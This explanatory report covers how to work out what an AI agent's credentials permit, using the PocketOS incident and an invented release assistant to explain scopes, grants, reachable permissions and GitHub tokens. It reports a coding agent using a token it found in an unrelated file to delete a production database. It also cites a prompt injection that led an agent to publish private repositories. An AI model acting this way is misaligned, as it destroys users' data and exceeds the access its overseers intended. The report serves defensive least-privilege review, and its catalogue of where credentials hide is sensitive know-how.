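# Working out what an AI agent's credentials allow it to do

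## What a credential permits and what a job description says

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of actions, such as running commands or calling other software, to finish a task. To act on a code host, a cloud account or a server, the agent must present a credential, which is a secret or signed token that the system accepts as proof of who is calling. API keys, OAuth tokens and SSH keys are all credentials. People usually set up a credential for one job, but the system that receives it enforces only the credential's own limits, which often allow much more than the job requires. Working out what a credential allows is a problem in access control, the part of computer security concerned with who may do what to which resource.

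### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 it kept its live production database on a storage volume at Railway, a hosting company. On April 24 a coding agent (the editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the first account of what followed, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. It looked for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to send Railway a single request. Within nine seconds, the request had deleted the production volume and, as far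 as Crane could tell, its backups. The newest copy he could restore was three months old.

Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains (the web addresses of his services) with Railway's command-line tool. He writes that Railway did not warn him when he created it that it could also delete volumes, and that he would never have stored it if he had known.

Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by its head of solutions, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, agrees with Crane's on most of the facts. The token had account-wide access, the broadest Railway offers. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make it obvious which kind to pick. He also confirms that the API deleted the volume immediately, whereas a person deleting it in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it.

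Crane wrote his post about thirty hours after the deletion, when Railway could not yet tell him whether the data could be recovered. By April 27 he had announced that Railway had recovered everything, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the interface, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster.

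Crane's post also reproduces a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behaviour, produced afterwards on request, is weak evidence of why it acted. The agent's reasons did not affect what the token permitted, because Railway's API would have accepted the same request from anyone who held it.

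### Limits by resource and limits by operation

The two accounts disagree about whether Crane could have made a safer token. He writes that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted by operation, environment or resource, and that each one is "effectively root", the user with full control of a Unix machine. Abdelwahab replies that Railway has four ways to authenticate, from broad to narrow, and that "the right scope existed". Railway's *Public API* and *Scopes & User Consent* describe the four ways as follows.

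| Token type | Where it works | What it can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Every workspace and resource open to the user | Anything the user may do |
| Workspace token | One workspace | No separate limit by operation |
| Project token | One environment in one project | No separate limit by operation |
| OAuth token | The workspaces or projects that the user selects | Whatever the approved access level (viewer, member or admin) allows |

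A credential can be limited by resource or by operation, such as adding a domain, restarting a service or deleting a volume. Railway's middle two token types are limited by resource, so Crane is wrong that nothing narrower by resource existed. In January, three months before the deletion, Railway had also announced an OAuth login that lets users choose which workspaces or projects to share. Railway (2026) presented it as a way to have fewer API keys lying around. Crane is close to right about operations, because none of the three tokens that a user creates by hand can be limited to managing domains.

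This matters for Abdelwahab's claim about the right scope. Crane does not say which environment his domains belonged to, but custom domains usually point at production services. If his did, the narrowest hand-made token for the job was a project token for the production environment, and the agent deleted a production volume. Railway's documentation lists no exclusion for volume deletion, so unless an undocumented one exists, that token would have permitted the same request. A token for the staging environment ought to have blocked it, but could not have managed production domains. A project token would still have been worth having, because it would have kept the agent out of the account's other projects.

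Railway does limit people by operation. According to Railway's *Project Members*, an Editor can deploy code and change a project's settings but cannot take destructive actions such as deleting a service. OAuth access levels follow these roles, so an OAuth token below admin level should carry similar restrictions. But the login code in version 5.6.1 of Railway's command-line tool requests admin access to workspaces and projects, along with access to SSH keys. Railway's guide for agents gives the advice "Choose the narrowest token that does the job" for API tokens, but it recommends this command-line tool to any coding agent on a user's machine.

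After the incident, Railway changed the API so that deleted volumes stay recoverable for 48 hours, according to its *Changelog #0288*. This is a real improvement, but an account token made for domains can still delete a production volume. The owner just has two days to notice. Anyone reviewing an agent should note separately whether a credential permits an operation and whether someone can undo it.

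### How a system decides

A system that receives a request has to establish who is calling (authentication) and then whether that caller may do what was requested (authorization). The system identifies the caller as a principal, which is the user, service account or role it attributes the request to. A service account is an identity made for software rather than for a person. An agent may have its own service account, or it may use a person's credential, in which case the system attributes the agent's requests to that person.

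In authorization, a permission is an operation together with the resource on which the system allows it. "Delete a volume" is therefore only an operation, while "delete this staging volume" and "delete this production volume" are two different permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) also defines a permission as an operation–resource pair.

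A principal gets its permissions through grants. A grant is a decision, usually made by an administrator or by a user clicking "approve", to give permissions to a principal or an application. Administrators seldom grant permissions one at a time. They usually assign a role, which is a named bundle of permissions, or write a policy, which is a rule that allows or denies operations on resources, sometimes under conditions such as the time of day. In some clouds, a role is also a principal that software can act as. A token may also carry scopes, which are named limits that each cover a set of operations. In *Scopes*, from the documentation of Appwrite, another hosting platform, a grant needs both a scope, which supplies the "what", and the user's choice of projects, which supplies the "where". Scopes and policies often contain wildcards, which are patterns that match many operations or resources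 at once, including ones the provider adds later.

The request that deleted the PocketOS volume consisted of the address of Railway's API, the token, the name of the operation and the identifier of the volume. Railway's server matched the token to an account and authorized the deletion because the account was entitled to delete its own volumes. Abdelwahab's summary, "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs", omits this authorization step. A mutation is a request that changes data.

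Nothing in the request referred to domains, staging or the task, which is normal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that anyone who holds a static API key can use it, so the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one. OAuth scopes are finer, but a scope for sending email does not specify who should receive the email or for what task. Some newer tokens work only if the caller also holds a private key. This makes a stolen token much less useful, but it does not show that the rightful holder is using the token for an authorized purpose.

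The issuer's intention does not by itself limit what a credential permits either. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), which covers a later and unrelated security incident at Railway, describes a credential that the company meant only for build work but that another of its internal systems accepted.

### Instructions and tool lists

Most agents come with a workflow description, which says what the agent is supposed to do and includes its instructions and the list of tools it may use. The instructions, at least, don't determine what the agent *can* do. They go to the model and influence which requests it sends, but the server handling those requests never receives them.

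Crane reports that at PocketOS, both Cursor's standing instructions and his own project rules warned against destructive actions, and he concludes that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". Several security executives say much the same in *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026). Some of them run companies that sell the controls they recommend, so their agreement should not count for much, but the argument does not depend on it. The server never receives these instructions, so they cannot change how it responds to a request.

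Instructions can still be useful, because a clear prohibition may well reduce how often an agent attempts a deletion. But when the agent does attempt one, the credential's permissions determine whether it is allowed, regardless of the instructions.

Tool lists are harder to judge because some of them do limit what an agent can do. A tool list names the functions that the agent's software offers to the model. If one of these functions is a command shell, the rest of the list hardly limits the agent, since a shell can run almost any program and send almost any request. The agent at PocketOS didn't need a "delete volume" tool because it used curl, an ordinary utility for sending web requests.

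Suppose instead that the agent has no shell and cannot read the credential, which is stored on a tool server. A tool server is a program that performs operations at the agent's request, often with its own credentials. The agent can then use the credential only through the functions the server offers, even if the credential would allow more. Abdelwahab makes this case for Railway's own tool server but takes it too far when he writes that, because the server has a fixed set of tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". An agent limited to a fixed set of operations can still do damage if some of those operations are harmful.

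Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that an agent which authenticates to such a server gains every tool the server exposes, with no further check for each tool. The reviewer therefore has to list all of the server's tools, even if the workflow description mentions only two.

### The basic rule

Effective permissions are what a credential allows now, after the system has applied every grant, limit and denial. Most access-control systems compute them in some version of the following way:

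$$\text{effective} = \big((G_1 \cup G_2 \cup \dots) \cap L_1 \cap L_2 \cap \dots\big) \setminus D$$

Each letter stands for a set of permissions. The $G$s are grants, which combine by union because a permission needs only one grant. The $L$s are limits, such as a token's scopes, which combine by intersection because a permission must be within every limit. $D$ is the set of explicit denials, which the system removes even if a grant includes them. A permission that no grant includes is excluded by default.

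Suppose a service account manages one staging service and its volume. Its "viewer" role lets it read the service's logs, and its "operator" role lets it restart the service and delete the volume. Its token has a scope that covers reading logs and restarting. An administrator has also written a policy that denies restarts to all service accounts.

| Operation | Granted by | Inside the token's scope? | Explicitly denied? | Effective? |
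|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Viewer role | Yes | No | Yes |
| Restart service | Operator role | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delete volume | Operator role | No | No | No |

The union of the grants contains all three permissions. Intersecting it with the scope removes deletion, and subtracting the denial removes restarts, so the token can only read logs.

The token's scope blocks deletion, while a denial blocks restarts. If a developer replaces the token with one that has no scope restriction, the agent can delete again but still can't restart anything, whereas if an administrator withdraws the denial, it regains only restarts. Adding a third role that also grants deletion changes nothing while the scoped token is in use. A reviewer should therefore record why each permission is missing, as well as which ones are.

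A scope limits what a token can do and can't add permissions that the principal lacks, though people often misread scopes as grants. Railway's OAuth documentation gives an example. If an application requests admin access to a workspace and the user who approves it is only a member, the token gets member-level access.

Explicit denials are rarer than limits, and some platforms hardly use them. Railway seems to have one. In a support thread titled *OAuth deploy flow failing on project token creation*, Railway's support bot says that OAuth tokens cannot create project tokens, whatever their scope. The reason it gives is that the project token would keep working after the user revoked the OAuth grant that produced it. That makes sense, though a support bot is a poor authority.

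The PocketOS token's grants covered everything that Crane's account could do. The token added no limit and Railway applied no denial, so the token's effective permissions were the same as the account's.

The rule is a simplified model, and real platforms depart from it in places. Conditions on policies complicate it most. If a policy applies only to requests from an office network, the effective permissions depend on the network, and a list of them is accurate only for the circumstances it states. A reviewer can check a doubtful entry with a probe, which is a test request sent with the credential to learn whether the system would allow the operation.

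### Effective and reachable permissions

The formula covers one credential at a time, so it leaves out cases where a credential lets its holder obtain another, for instance by reading a file that contains a key or by asking a service to issue a new token. An agent's reachable permissions are the effective permissions of the credentials it starts with, plus those of every credential it can obtain by using them, directly or through other credentials.

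At PocketOS, the agent had access to files for a staging task, and one of them contained the domain token, which nobody had given the agent. The agent therefore had a way to delete the production volume from the moment the task began. A review of only the credentials the task required would have missed this.

Parkinson and colleagues categorize permissions differently. Their term "effective authority" includes everything an agent can cause to happen, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach, so it corresponds to what this report calls reachable permissions. They propose a system that lends an agent permissions for short periods and counts them against a budget. They say the system's most demanding assumption is that every way the agent can act passes through the component that issues the credentials. That assumption is false if a tool contains a forgotten key.

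The permission gap is the set of permissions an agent can reach but its workflow description does not call for. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The job needs two read-only tools. With a broad, older-style GitHub token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can access.

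Security engineers have long called the aim of closing this gap least privilege, the principle that a program or person should hold only the permissions the work requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the principle to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder and argues that it suits agents particularly well. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions for each task, and an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however clever it is. The argument is sound for credentials that the agent cannot get elsewhere. Limiting permissions by task would not have helped PocketOS unless somebody had also found the token in the file.

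### A release assistant

An invented agent will serve as the example from here on. A software company uses a release assistant to prepare each new version of its product. Its workflow description contains four actions:

1. Read the merged changes in one repository.
2. Write one release-notes document.
3. Upload files to one staging bucket (a bucket is a container for files in cloud storage).
4. Restart one service on one staging host.

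To do this work the assistant holds the following credentials:

- a classic GitHub token;
- a Google Drive OAuth grant;
- an AWS role, AWS being Amazon's cloud platform;
- an SSH key, which lets its holder log in to remote machines;
- the variables of a CI job (CI is continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of code).

Each of the four actions pairs an operation with a resource, so the workflow description is already close to a short list of permissions. The credentials do not come in that form. The term "classic GitHub token" doesn't show which other repositories the token can access, and "SSH key" doesn't show how many machines would accept the key. The assistant's instructions don't include this information either.

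## Finding every credential an agent can use

The release assistant's list of five credentials includes only the ones somebody remembered, so a reviewer has to search for the full set where the agent runs.

An agent holds a credential if its process, or any program it starts, can read the credential. It also holds a credential it can't read if it can get a tool server or other program to use it, because the receiving system responds to the request the same way in both cases. If the agent could get a credential only by first using another one, the reviewer considers it later, when working out the agent's reachable permissions.

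The search should run under the agent's operating-system user, on the same machine or in the same container, from a shell started the same way as the agent. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, a variable set in a shell lasts for that terminal session, while one in a settings file applies every time the program runs. A check from a different terminal can therefore miss a key or find one that the agent never gets.

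The reviewer should run the search rather than ask the agent to do it, because the search's output may end up in the model's context. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent, and found credential leaks in 520. Of the 1,371 leaks it attributed to careless rather than malicious code, 73.5% came from ordinary print and logging statements, which leak credentials because agent software passes a script's output to the model. The reviewer should therefore print the names of variables without their values.

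### Where to look

| Place | Who can read or use the credential | Do child processes get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | The process, usually other processes of the same user, and the machine's administrator | Yes, as a copy, unless the parent removes it |
| Project and home-directory files | Any process whose user may open the file | Yes, by opening the same file |
| Saved command-line logins | Any process that can run the tool as that user | Yes, by running the same tool |
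| SSH agent socket | Any process that can open the socket (use only) | Yes, they inherit the variable that gives its location |
| Cloud metadata endpoint | Any process that can reach its network address | Yes, if they have the same network access |
| Mounted service-account token | Any process in the container that may open the file | Yes, by opening the same file |
| Tool-server configuration | Any process that may open the file, plus the tool server itself | The tool server gets the values at startup; other children can open the file |
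| Connectors | Any agent session with the connector switched on (use only) | Not by inheritance |
| Browser sessions | Any process that can control the browser or read its profile | Not by inheritance, but a child may be able to do either |

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that coding agents inherit whatever credentials are in the developer's environment, such as an SSH key, a GitHub token, a cloud profile or a package-registry token. File permissions don't prevent this if the agent runs as the developer, because it can then read even files restricted to their owner. The files that usually hold credentials are `.env` in the project, `.aws/credentials` and `.npmrc` in the home directory, shell startup files and command history. The paper also describes the 2025 attack on Nx, a set of build tools, in which malicious packages used AI command-line tools already installed on developers'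 machines to look for secrets. The attackers collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines.

The agent's own files need checking too. When a Claude Code user chooses "allow always" for a command, the program saves the exact command, including any key in it, in a settings file in the project, according to Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*. Deployments of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, often keep credentials for model providers, messaging platforms, plugins and local services in one place, according to *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026).

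Command-line tools for GitHub and the large clouds save the user's login. Some store the token in the system keychain instead of a text file, but an AI agent that can run the tool can still use the login, and GitHub's tool will print the token on request. An SSH agent (unrelated to AI) is a program that keeps private keys in memory and signs login requests for other programs. A process connected to its socket can log in with any key the SSH agent has loaded, but can't copy the keys.

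On a cloud machine, credentials may come from the provider's metadata endpoint instead of a file. This is an internal network address from which software on the machine can request temporary credentials for the machine's role. The endpoint does not normally check which user or program is asking, so an agent with a shell can usually get these credentials. Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, by default puts a service-account token in a file inside each container, even if the program there never calls Kubernetes.

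Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* points out that tool-server credentials can be on the server or in the configuration of the client that connects to it. *MCP-38* (2026) notes that these servers often run with the privileges of the user who hosts them, so they can also reach that user's other credentials. Configuration formats vary between products, but *Agent Audit* (2026) presents a scanner that reads nine of them. The reviewer has to ask a remote server's operator how the server logs in to the service behind it, because the agent's machine may contain no information about this. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that that login often relies on custom code.

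Connectors are links to services such as email or file storage that a user switches on in an AI product's settings. The AI company usually stores the tokens, so the reviewer won't find them by searching the user's machine and has to read the settings page. If the agent controls a browser with a logged-in session, it can also do whatever the logged-in person can do by clicking. South warns that such agents bypass the controls that services build into their APIs, including scopes.

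### Counts of secrets in agent configuration

The largest count comes from GitGuardian, which sells secret-detection software. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) lists 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub in 2025. GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when it found them. The true share may be higher, since no automatic check exists for many kinds of key. GitGuardian partly blames official setup guides that show users how to paste keys into these files.

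Other 2026 measurements are smaller:

- Lakera checked about 46,500 packages on the npm registry and found 428 that included a Claude Code settings file. Of those files, 33 contained credentials. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) covered the scan in April.
- *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found text resembling a credential in the configuration files of 318 out of 10,008 public repositories, or 3.18%. This is not a rate for agent configuration. Only 846 of the repositories had any, the scan also covered CI workflow files, and nobody had checked the matches by hand.
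- Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source tool servers in which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on static keys or personal tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth.

The first three sources count secrets that people published, mostly by mistake, so they are weak evidence of how many a private agent setup contains. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories and 5.6% of public ones, which suggests that private setups contain more.

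In late 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud 2 stole secrets from 6,943 machines, 59% of which were CI runners (the machines that execute CI jobs). GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) analyzes the stolen data and identifies 33,185 unique secrets. It reports that about 30% of the machines held more than ten secrets, but the counts on its web page work out to 44%. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting the copy in the agent's configuration may leave the agent with about seven others.

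### Identifying a credential

A credential's format often shows who issued it. Long-lived AWS access keys begin with `AKIA`, and classic GitHub tokens with `ghp_`. But prefixes can be ambiguous, since both OpenAI and Anthropic issue keys that begin with `sk-`, and many credentials have no prefix. GitGuardian could link only 55.4% of the secrets it found in 2025 to a particular service. For the rest, the reviewer has to infer the service from the variable's name, the surrounding file or the program that uses the credential. Database connection strings are easier to trace because they usually contain the server's address and the user name.

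Some tokens contain a readable description of themselves. The decoded examples in Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) include the issuer, the subject (normally the user), the client application, the scopes and the expiry time. Some also have an "actor" field for the agent acting on the subject's behalf. Decoding needs no key, but the reviewer should do it locally, because pasting a live token into a website gives the website a working credential.

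Most large services also accept a "who am I" request, which returns the principal behind a credential. On AWS the command is `aws sts get-caller-identity`, and it works even for a principal with no other permissions. GitHub has a `/user` request that returns the account. These requests change nothing, but they use the credential and may appear in security logs, so the reviewer should warn whoever monitors the logs. The reviewer should also check that the command used the right credential. Many command-line tools use a key in an environment variable instead of a saved login when both are present, so the same command can return one principal in the reviewer's terminal and another in the agent's. SSH keys have no issuer to query, since each host's configuration determines which account a key opens.

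The principal may not be the person who stored the credential. Suppose the release engineer who set up the release assistant needed a GitHub token quickly, so the lead engineer, who administers the company's GitHub organization, created one and sent it over chat. (This is plausible, since GitGuardian reports that 28% of incidents in 2025 arose entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira.) The file's history contains the release engineer's name, but the `/user` request returns the lead engineer's account. The assistant can therefore do whatever the lead engineer can do on GitHub, within the token's scopes.

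The issuer's settings page, administration console or audit log should show when the credential was created and sometimes who owns it. The owner is the person who is responsible for the principal and can have the credential revoked. A user account's owner is usually obvious, but there may be nobody anyone can name as the owner of a service account. The creation date can then help, because a ticket or code change from the same week often shows who wanted the credential and why.

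### Whose permissions to count

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the program choosing an action, the user who requested the task, the software holding the credential and the service receiving the request may all be different. The reviewer has to know which of them the service checks before allowing a request.

An agent with its own identity has a service account or role, and the reviewer counts what that account or role may do, regardless of who gives the agent instructions. An agent with a user's delegated identity acts for whoever is using it, and its permissions should be the overlap between what that user may do and what the agent may do. With a shared or creator's identity, everyone who uses the agent acts through one person's account or one team key, so the reviewer counts the permissions of that account or key, whoever is asking.

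Okta tested an agent connected to a tool server for salary data. In its example, Charlie, an engineer, may read only his own salary. Alice, who plans compensation, may read all salaries, and Bob, the finance chief, may also change them.

- If the agent has its own identity with permission to read all salaries, Charlie can read all salaries through it.
- If it uses delegated identity, Charlie gets his own salary and Alice gets everyone's.
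- If Bob built the agent and left his own login in it, Charlie can change anyone's pay.

Okta's test compared versions of the first two. When it registered the agent as an ordinary service application, Charlie's session received a token that allowed it to read and change every salary. When the agent had a separate identity tied to the user's, Okta's server refused the request. Okta sells the second design, and its test shows that the excessive access is possible, not how common it is. The token with the excessive permissions still listed Charlie as its subject, so a reviewer who checked only the subject field would have counted Charlie's permissions and missed the application's.

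"Acting on behalf of a user" is also ambiguous. An agent may carry a signed statement of who the user is, or it may take over the user's role or login. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* warns that taking over the role gives the agent the user's full permission set for the session and makes the audit trail less clear. South calls this impersonation and recommends replacing it with delegation that keeps the agent distinguishable from the user. While an agent still impersonates the user, the reviewer has to count everything the user can do as something the agent can do.

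Delegation also makes the inventory longer, because an agent's permissions depend on which user it is acting for. A reviewer can list the permissions for each group of users, or start with the user who has the most permissions. Agents in a shared chat channel are even harder to inventory, because they can serve several people with different permissions at once, and South finds no popular protocol that supports this.

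One agent can combine all three arrangements. The release assistant uses the lead engineer's identity on GitHub and a delegated identity on Google Drive. On AWS, it has its own identity if nothing else uses its role.

### The inventory record

Each credential gets one row, however many copies of it exist. The row should never contain the secret itself, or the inventory becomes another place to steal it from. A cryptographic hash of a long random key is enough to recognise further copies. For the release assistant's GitHub token, the row looks like this:

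| Location | Issuer | Principal | Owner | Expiry | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `GH_TOKEN` in the assistant's settings file; second copy in its tool-server configuration | GitHub | Lead engineer's user account | Lead engineer | None | Read merged changes in one repository |

If the reviewer cannot establish an entry, they should mark it "unknown" and keep it on the list of things to find out. An unknown principal is the most serious case, because the reviewer cannot tell whose permissions to count.

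## API keys and personal access tokens

The inventory shows that the release assistant's GitHub token lets it act as the lead engineer, but not how much of the engineer's access the token grants. The same question applies to every API key, a string that a program sends with each request to identify the account it is using. A personal access token is an API key that a user creates so that software can act as them.

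### What limits a key

A key's settings can limit it by resource, by operation, by both or not at all.

| What the key's settings limit | Example | What the holder can do | What the reviewer has to look up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Railway account token | Anything the user may do | The user's own permissions |
| Resources | Railway project token | Any operation open to such a token, in one environment | The provider's list of operations |
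| Operations | Stripe restricted key | The chosen operations, anywhere in the Stripe account | Everything the account contains |
| Both | Fine-grained GitHub token | The chosen operations in the chosen repositories | The token's settings and the owner's role in each repository |

When users create a restricted key in Stripe, a payment processor, they set each type of record to no access, read or write. A key that can write refunds can refund any payment in the account, whichever customer made it.

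An unrestricted key can gain permissions after its owner creates it. For example, some older Google keys began to work with the company's Gemini models.

Classic GitHub tokens have scopes that limit operations, but they work in every repository their owner can access. Ayrey writes in *TruffleHog Now Analyzes Permissions Of API Keys and Passwords* that senior developers may have gained access to hundreds of repositories over a decade. His company makes software that analyzes leaked keys, and he gives no figures for how common this is. But he is right that a reviewer has to consider operations and resources together, because a token that can write to 100 repositories is much more dangerous than one that can only read them.

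### Working out a classic GitHub token

The reviewer starts with the token's scopes. GitHub returns them in a response header, which is a line of information that comes before the content of a response. This command prints the headers without printing the token:

```
curl -sI -H "Authorization: Bearer $GH_TOKEN" https://api.github.com/user
```

For the release assistant, the relevant header is `X-OAuth-Scopes: repo`. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* explains that a second header, `X-Accepted-OAuth-Scopes`, lists the scopes GitHub checks for that request, and that GitHub drops any scope that another one already includes. A token created with `user` and `user:email` therefore shows only `user`.

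A token with an empty scope list may still be able to write code to public repositories. According to *PAT Scope Filtering*, Glama's copy of a GitHub document, the header leaves out the `public_repo` scope, which allows this.

The next step is to look up which operations each scope covers, because scope names mean different things on different services. On Mesa, another code host, the `write` scope is enough to permanently delete a repository, according to Mesa's *Delete repository*. GitHub has a separate scope for deletion.

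GitHub's `repo` scope covers much more than code. GitHub describes it as full access to public and private repositories, including their collaborators, invitations, deployment statuses and webhooks. (A webhook is a message that GitHub sends to another server when a certain event happens.) The scope also covers some organization-level resources, such as projects, team memberships and webhooks. A token with `repo` can also create public and private repositories, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for repositories*.

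Some operations need a scope of their own:

| Operation | Scope needed |
|---|---|
| Delete a repository | `delete_repo` |
| Add or change a workflow file | `workflow` |
| Publish a package | `write:packages` |
| Delete a package | `delete:packages` |
| Manage the user's public keys | `admin:public_key` |
| Fully manage an organization | `admin:org` |

A token normally needs the `workflow` scope to commit a workflow file, which contains instructions for GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI system. Without that scope, it can commit a workflow file only if another branch of the same repository has a file with the same path and contents. The token can therefore copy an existing workflow to another branch but can't write a new one. It can also change a build script that an existing workflow runs, because the script is not a workflow file.

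Deleting a repository requires the `delete_repo` scope and admin access to that repository. GitHub still refuses the request if an organization has forbidden its members to delete its repositories, according to *Delete a repository*, as reproduced by hugo697. But a token that can't delete a repository may still be able to destroy much of its contents. With write access, it can commit the removal of every file, delete unprotected branches or overwrite their history. Somebody with a recent copy could probably restore the code.

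### The owner's role in each repository

According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token with the `admin:org` scope gives no administrative access to an organization that the token's owner does not own, because scopes only limit what the owner may do.

The reviewer therefore needs to know the owner's role in each repository. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five, from least to most access: Read, Triage, Write, Maintain and Admin. Even Read lets users open issues, comment, submit reviews and make a copy of the repository (a fork). Write also lets them push code, merge pull requests (proposed sets of changes to the code) and edit other people's comments. Users with Write can't push to protected branches, which usually include the main one. Only Admin lets them manage access, change whether the repository is public, or delete it.

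When GitHub's API lists repositories, each record shows whether the user has `pull`, `push` and `admin` access. These three flags can't distinguish all five of GitHub's repository roles, so the reviewer may need to check the settings page when the exact role matters. The API returns 30 repositories at a time by default, and 100 at most, so a reviewer who reads only the first page could miss some.

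For a repository $r$, let $R_r$ be the operations that the owner's role allows and $S$ the operations that the token's scopes cover. Let $D_r$ be whatever the organization blocks. Then:

$$\text{effective}(r) = (R_r \cap S) \setminus D_r$$

An organization can block classic tokens, in which case $D_r$ contains every operation on its private repositories. If an organization uses SAML single sign-on (a central login for all its members), the token's owner also has to authorize the token for that organization before it works there.

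### The release assistant's token

Suppose the lead engineer can read 40 repositories, write to 25 of them and administer 3 of those 25. Those 3 are the only repositories in the company's own GitHub organization. The lead engineer owns the organization, and owners have admin access to every repository in it. The other 37 belong to customers and partners who have given the lead engineer access over the years, with the Write role on 22 and the Read role on 15. None of the organizations involved blocks classic tokens.

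The token has only the `repo` scope, which gives the following result:

| Operation | Repositories where the owner may do it | Does `repo` cover it? | Repositories where the token can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read code and merged changes, open issues, comment | 40 | Yes | 40 |
| Push to unprotected branches, merge pull requests, edit releases | 25 | Yes | 25 |
| Push to protected branches | 3 | Yes | 3 |
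| Manage collaborators and webhooks | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Change branch protection or make a repository public | 3 | Yes, as no separate scope exists | 3 |
| Add or change workflow files | 25 | No | None, apart from copies of existing files |
| Delete packages | 3 | No | None |
| Delete the repository | 3 | No | None |

The assistant needs only to read merged changes in one repository. This token also lets it read 39 others and write to 25 in total. Of those 25, 22 belong to other companies, which may not know that the assistant exists. They gave access to a person, and the token extends that access to any program that holds it.

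The table leaves out permissions that don't depend on any of the 40 repositories. The token can create a new public repository in the company's organization, and it can open issues in public projects that the lead engineer has never worked on. Either would let the assistant publish something it had read in a customer's private repository. Because the lead engineer owns the organization, the organization-wide part of `repo` also matters. GitHub lists team memberships under both `repo` and `admin:org` and doesn't explain how the two differ. Until someone tests this, the reviewer should assume that the token can change who belongs to the company's teams.

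The token can't open private repositories outside the 40. But if another customer invites the lead engineer to a private repository, the token will open that one too, without anyone changing its settings.

### Fine-grained tokens

In October 2022, GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens, which can be limited to a single repository. Each token works only on resources belonging to one user or organization, called its resource owner. The person creating the token can select repositories and choose a level of access for each permission, such as `contents` (the code) or `pull_requests`. The creator's own role in each repository still limits what the token can do.

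For the release assistant, the lead engineer could create a token for the company's organization, select one repository, and grant read access to `contents` and `pull_requests`. This token would let the assistant read the merged changes, but not write anywhere or open any customer's private repositories. The assistant could still read customers' public repositories, because every fine-grained token includes read access to all public repositories on GitHub.

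Fine-grained permissions are not always narrower than scopes. A classic token can create repositories with the `repo` scope but needs `delete_repo` to delete them. A fine-grained token needs write access to `administration` to create a repository in an organization. Fine-grained tokens use the same permissions as GitHub's apps, and an older edition of GitHub's documentation on app permissions places deletion under `administration` too. If GitHub has not changed this since, a fine-grained token that someone set up to create repositories can also delete them, provided its owner has admin access.

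There are still legitimate reasons to use a classic token. According to GitHub, a fine-grained token cannot do any of the following:

- work in several organizations at once;
- access packages;
- contribute to repositories where the user is only an outside collaborator, or to public ones where the user is not a member;
- use the Checks API, through which programs report test results.

None of these applies to the assistant, which works in one repository belonging to the company. A reviewer who finds a classic token elsewhere should ask whether the job needs one of these features or whether somebody just followed a setup guide. GitHub's instructions for its tool server, for example, list `repo` under "minimum scopes".

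The reviewer can't check a fine-grained token by reading its scopes, because GitHub doesn't return the `X-OAuth-Scopes` header for it. Review Board, a code review tool, instead tests for the permissions it needs by sending a request that requires them, according to its *Support GitHub fine-grained PATs* (2026). If the request succeeds, that shows the token can do what the program needs, but not what else it can do. To find that out, the reviewer needs the token's settings page, and so probably the help of whoever created it.

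### Forty tools for a two-tool task

Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects through GitHub's own tool server, using a classic token with the `repo` scope. It needs two read-only tools on one repository but has about 40 tools, including 16 that can write. The user in the paper's worked example has 50 repositories, so there are about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, of which the task needs two. The true total is somewhat lower because not every tool acts on a repository, but most of the access is still unrelated to the task.

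This excess access makes a known attack possible. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of a malicious instruction in a public repository that led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. Excess access can also matter without an attacker. They cite a test of 11 language-model agents with 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases.

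A fine-grained token with read access to the one repository would have prevented the attack, as the paper argues. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that might involve a different repository. Users who have to change the token for each task may well go back to a broad one. They could instead create a separate token for each kind of job, since GitHub allows up to 50 fine-grained tokens per user. This helps only if the agent can't read the tokens meant for other jobs.

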